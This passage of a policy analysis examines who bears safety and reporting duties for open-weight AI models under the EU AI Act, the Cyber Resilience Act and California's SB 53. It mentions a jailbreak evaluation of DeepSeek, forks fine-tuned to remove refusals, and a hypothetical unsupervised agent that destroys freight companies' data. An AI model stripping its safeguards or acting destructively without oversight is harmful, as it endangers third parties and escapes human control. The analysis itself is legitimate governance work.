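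The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House, would require large developers to hire an auditor with access to technical experts in frontier-model safety. A collective with no legal form would have trouble signing a contract with an auditor, although one member could sign it personally and accept the liability. Few volunteer projects will face this problem soon, because they would first have to meet the revenue and spending tests. In the meantime, outsiders don't need permission to examine whatever a project has published.

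### Which member of a consortium is the provider?

The Commission's guidelines give the example of a consortium that has various people or organisations develop a model for it and then places the model on the EU market. The consortium's coordinator is "usually" the provider, but the consortium itself might be, depending on the case. If someone develops a model and uploads it to another organisation's repository, the developer is the provider, not the host. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that enforcement will follow these guidelines.

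The AI Act's definition of a provider lists natural and legal persons, public authorities, agencies and any "other body". "Other body" may be broad enough to include an unregistered collective. The FRONTIER Act refers to an "entity" but doesn't define the word.

If BigScience trained BLOOM today, Hugging Face would probably be the provider. It couldn't rely on the rule for hosts, because it also coordinated the project. In Nous Research's network, the coordinator is a program on a blockchain that assigns work to participating machines. A program can't be a provider, so the Commission would presumably treat Nous as the provider, because it designed the network and started the run.

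Making the coordinator responsible makes sense for evidence about training, since that person or organisation is likely to know what data the project used and which tests it ran. But the role doesn't provide money or authority over the other members. An academic who agreed to chair a project's weekly meetings could turn out to be the provider of a systemic-risk model. Collaborations that expect to pass 10^25 operations would do well to agree in writing who will be responsible before they start, because the first notification may be due before training begins.

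A developer can also move the duties to someone else by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If a company then builds the model into a product for the EU market, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The company has customers and money, but it may not have the training records needed to write the documentation. A licence that excluded the EU also wouldn't be open source in the usual sense.

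### Who else could gather the evidence?

The coordinator is one of several possible duty-holders. None of them can see the whole life of an open model.

| Possible duty-holder | What it can know | What it can control | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation that supports the project | What the project publishes or tells it | Donations, trademarks, servers | It vouches for work it doesn't direct |
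| Coordinator of a consortium | Training data, design, test results | The schedule and the official release | It may have no budget, or stop work when the project ends |
| Whoever pays for compute | How much computing the run used | Whether the run continues | It may never see the model, and there may be dozens of payers |
| First publisher | Which version went out, and when | The official copy | It may be one volunteer with a password, or someone who leaked the weights |
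| Hosting platform | Uploaders, downloads, the stated origin of forks | Copies on its own site | It can't see how people use the model, and copies move elsewhere |
| Company that builds a product on the model | Its own customers' requests and complaints | Its own product | It sees a small part of the model's use and didn't do the training |
| Public testing institute | What the model can do in tests | Nothing, unless a law gives it powers | It usually starts after release and can't test everything |

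A foundation that supports an open-source project may have little authority over it. Software in the Public Interest, an American non-profit, holds money and trademarks for Debian, but Debian's constitution gives it no say in the project's technical decisions. If a law made such a foundation responsible for a model's safety, the foundation would have to either stop supporting the project or take control of it, which many volunteers would dislike.

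Whoever pays for computing has the most influence before training starts. The French bodies that supported BLOOM could have made testing a condition of the grant. This works for one large public sponsor, but not for a run that uses spare machines from 30 donors, each of whom sees only a small part of it.

A public institute can run the expensive tests, and open weights make its work easier. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's open-weight models. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The center didn't need DeepSeek's help, but it published its results after people had already downloaded the models. A volunteer project that keeps its weights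 private until release could offer them to an institute beforehand.

After a model's release, safety evidence has to come mostly from companies and platforms. A company that offers a medical chatbot can notice when the underlying model gives dangerous advice. A hosting platform can notice that 40 forks of the same model advertise the removal of its safeguards. Neither duty requires anyone to monitor what people do on their own computers, a requirement SB 1000 also avoids for content labels. Both the company and the platform would still miss an attacker who runs a private copy.

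### How the EU handles volunteer software

The EU has already had to decide who is responsible for the security of ordinary open-source software. Its *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", which include connected devices and software, and gives most of the duties to their manufacturers. The European Commission explains that supplying open-source software without making money from it isn't a commercial activity. The act also doesn't apply to people who contribute code to projects they aren't responsible for.

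The act recognises open-source software stewards as a category between manufacturers and volunteers. A steward is a "legal person", other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular open-source products intended for commercial use and ensures their viability. The act's examples include certain foundations. Lawmakers added the category after talking to the open-source community, according to GitHub's *What the EU’s new software legislation means for developers* (2024).

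Lawyers and developers disagree about whether an individual can be an open-source steward under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). OpenSSF's *OSS and the CRA* (2025), from a security group within the Linux Foundation, takes "legal person" in the Act's definition to mean a person or an organisation. OSADL's *What are "Open Source Stewards" in the scope of the CRA?* concludes that no individual can be a steward. OSADL's reading is probably right, since EU laws usually use "natural or legal person" to include individuals. On that reading, a collective with no legal form wouldn't be a steward either. OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook* says that not every project needs a steward.

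A steward's duties, which Prighter's *Obligations of open-source software stewards* reproduces, are fairly light:

- write and document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and the proper handling of vulnerabilities;
- cooperate with the authorities, and give them that documentation if they make a reasoned request;
- report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, to the extent that the steward takes part in developing the product;
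- report severe incidents that affect systems it provides for development, such as a server that builds the software.

Authorities can order a steward to correct a failure, according to OpenSSF's *OSS Stewards Obligations Checklist*. Stewards don't face the administrative fines that manufacturers do, according to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Because a July 2025 correction changed the limits of the penalty exclusions, ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* advises readers to check the exemption from fines in the corrected text.

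Manufacturers have heavier obligations and must exercise due diligence when they put open-source components in their products. If they find a vulnerability in a component, they should tell whoever maintains it and share details of any fix they have made, according to BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. Someone who maintains a library alone and for free may therefore have no duties under the Act, while every company that sells a product containing the library has to check it.

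A case from before these rules took effect suggests why the users of a project can gather safety evidence about it. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor that someone had hidden in XZ Utils, a compression tool maintained by volunteers. Most Linux distributions hadn't yet included the affected version in their stable releases. The project had no usage data and almost no staff, so the evidence had to come from someone who depended on the software.

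Reporting under the act began for manufacturers on 11 September 2026. It begins for stewards on 11 December 2027, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Both have to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due a month after the 72-hour notice.

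ENISA's platform already shows some of the difficulties an informal project would have. Someone with a personal EU account must register as the organisation's representative. An organisation without an establishment, representative, importer or distributor in the EU reports to the country where it has the most users, and Debian couldn't work out which country that was. ENISA also hasn't yet opened the platform to voluntary reports, so a maintainer with no duty to report can't use it to pass on a warning.

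### Should volunteers vouch for their own software?

Article 25 of the Cyber Resilience Act lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes for attesting that open-source software meets the act's security requirements. These programmes are meant to make manufacturers' checks easier. In April 2026, a group organised through the Eclipse Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, backed the idea. *ORC's Joint Statement* (Giacomoni, 2026) presents attestation as a way to reduce total compliance work and bring projects long-term funding.

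OpenSSF's *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance* argues against asking maintainers to attest to their own work, because lawyers and auditors will use any statement of assurance, even a voluntary one, to decide who bears the risk. Maintainers don't control how a manufacturer configures or combines their code, and stewards rarely direct daily development. The Eclipse Foundation has a related concern that the act is written as if stewards impose policies on projects, which isn't how decentralised projects usually work.

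OpenSSF's objection is convincing for attestations by unpaid maintainers, but Article 25 also lets users and other third parties make the assessment (reproduced in Better Regulation's *Security attestation of free and open-source software*, 2024). Several manufacturers could pay a specialist to examine a component they all use, and the maintainers wouldn't need to sign anything.

The same arrangement could pay for tests of an open-weight model. If a full set of dangerous-capability tests cost $2 million, 40 companies building on the model could split the cost at $50,000 each. They would have a reason to do so if they had to check the components they sell, as manufacturers do under the Cyber Resilience Act. Slater cites the steward category as an example of fitting duties to an actor's real role, but the AI Act has no equivalent for models.

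### Where AI capabilities differ from software flaws

The reporting rules for software depend on a definition that excludes most misuse of AI. ENISA describes an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a malicious actor has used in a system without the owner's permission. Someone who asks a downloaded model to help make a weapon is using their own computer, and the model may be working as its developers trained it to.

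People who run vulnerable software usually want the update because they are the ones at risk. After Freund's warning, distributions went back to earlier versions of XZ Utils within days. But a person who runs a model because it helps with cyberattacks has no reason to replace it with a safer version. The 14-day deadline for a final report would therefore be hard to apply, since it starts when a remedy becomes available and there may never be one.

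Security researchers can often reproduce a software flaw and point to the lines of code responsible. A test that fails to find a capability in a model doesn't prove that the capability is absent, because what the model can do depends on how people prompt it, what tools they connect to it and whether they have trained it further. Publicizing a finding about a model is also riskier, since a warning that a certain open model is good at designing toxins may mainly show people which one to download. Warnings about software flaws help users protect themselves once a fix exists.

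Some of the act's methods would still be useful for AI. An open-model project can have a written policy, a contact for reports and an agreed way to work with the authorities. Incidents such as a break-in at the server that distributes the weights resemble those the act covers. Companies can also check the models in their products, but only if they know where the models came from.

### What users of a fork can learn from its model card

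Companies often can't learn this from the documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, the paper that proposes a Safety Card, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026 and found that almost all had a model card.

| What the researchers found | Number of models out of 500 |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 |
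| An explicit licence | 425 |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 |

A model's download count barely predicted how thoroughly its developer had documented safety and permitted uses. Each company's habits mattered much more. Meta and Google used many safety-related terms in their model cards, while Alibaba used few in the cards for its Qwen models. The researchers counted words from a list based on a US government risk framework, so their results don't measure the quality of the evidence. A sentence saying that a model may produce harmful content could count even if nobody had tested for it, and the paper criticizes such disclaimers.

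Its more important finding is that developers often train a model on another model's answers, or use another model to judge which answers are good, and rarely disclose this in a standard way. It calls this hidden heritage. Someone who downloads such a model can't tell whether its refusals came from its own developers or from a different company's model. Software manufacturers can list a product's components and look up the known flaws in each, but a company that builds on a fork may have no such list.

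*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* also finds that usage policies give the original developers little power over forks. Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and publishes a separate usage policy that the models' cards don't mention. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use the model, and American courts are often sceptical of terms that users never had to accept. BigScience avoided part of this conflict by writing its restrictions on use into BLOOM's licence. But developers would still have to discover a violation before they could enforce such a licence, and it isn't settled whether copyright protects model weights.

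The paper proposes a version of Apache 2.0 with a usage policy attached, which would give up the usual open-source freedom to use software for any purpose. It also suggests that platforms remove models repeatedly linked to misuse and ask people to acknowledge safety information before downloading. The suggestions for platforms are more practical than the licence for volunteer projects, which can't afford lawsuits, but a platform can enforce them only on its own site. The researchers leave open whether better documentation would reduce misuse.

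They also recognise that safety information gets lost as people copy and modify models. One of their ideas is for platforms to attach signed, machine-readable information that follows a model into its forks. This would help developers trace a fork's history, but someone trying to hide its origin could remove the information.

### A collective, a fork and an incident

In a hypothetical case, a collective of 250 volunteers with no legal form trains a language model with 2 × 10^26 operations on donated machines. An engineer in Berlin coordinates the work and publishes the weights on a hosting site under Apache 2.0. A stranger then uses 10^21 operations to stop the model refusing harmful requests, and posts this fork under a username. Six months later, someone sets up an automated agent that runs on the fork and leaves it unsupervised. The agent breaks into several freight companies and destroys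 data worth $1.2 billion.

| Party | Must it report under SB 53? | Must it report under the EU AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| The collective | Probably, if it counts as one person | Possibly, if it is the provider |
| The coordinator | Only on the collective's behalf | Probably, as the usual provider |
| Donors of machines | No | No |
| Author of the fork | Probably not | No |
| Hosting site | No | No |
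| Whoever ran the agent | No | No, under the rules for models |

In California, the first problem is whether anyone is a frontier developer. SB 53 applies to a "person" who uses enough computing power. California's civil procedure rules let an unincorporated association be sued in its own name, which supports treating the collective as one person. If a court instead looked at each volunteer separately, the average contribution would be 8 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. No volunteer would then be a frontier developer, even though together they had trained a frontier model.

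If the collective does count, the attack fits SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, because the agent caused more than $1 billion in damage without meaningful human oversight. Developers have to report incidents that concern their own frontier models, and this one involved a stranger's fork. But the collective did almost all the training that made the attack possible, so the incident arguably concerns its model too. It would have 15 days to report the incident after discovering it, perhaps through the news. It could tell the state how it had trained the original model, but not who ran the agent or what instructions they gave.

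The collective wouldn't risk a penalty for not reporting the attack, because California's penalty clause covers only large developers. The freight companies could still report it to the state, whose reporting system is also open to the public. They would have better evidence of the attack than the collective, but they might not know which model was involved.

EU authorities should have had a name to contact before the incident. The model took more than 10^25 operations to train, so its provider should have notified the Commission when the volunteers planned the run. The collective could argue that the rules for general-purpose models don't apply because it never supplied the model in the course of a commercial activity. This argument would be weaker if one of its sponsors sold services based on the model.

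If the rules do apply, the coordinator in Berlin is probably the provider. The fork's author used far less than a third of the computing that trained the original model, and so doesn't become the provider. The Commission chose the one-third mark partly because it thinks an original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the model's risk. By implication, the coordinator should have foreseen smaller ones, including a fine-tune that removes refusals. She would have to report what she knew about the incident without undue delay and reconsider the model's risk assessment. She could also download the fork and test it, which would give the AI Office some useful evidence.

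Hermes 4, a fork that Nous Research published in August 2025, has already raised part of this issue. Nous built the largest version on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and advertised how seldom the model refused requests. Nous used far less than a third of the computing power that went into training Llama, so under the Commission's usual test Meta would remain the only provider, even though Nous knows more about how the fork behaves.

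In the invented case, neither the collective nor the coordinator can say who launched the agent. The hosting site may have an email address for the fork's author, and police could seek a court order to get it. But the author may be as hard to identify as the attacker, who could have downloaded the fork without an account. If the author had shared the fork through a peer-to-peer network instead, police would have no hosting site to ask.
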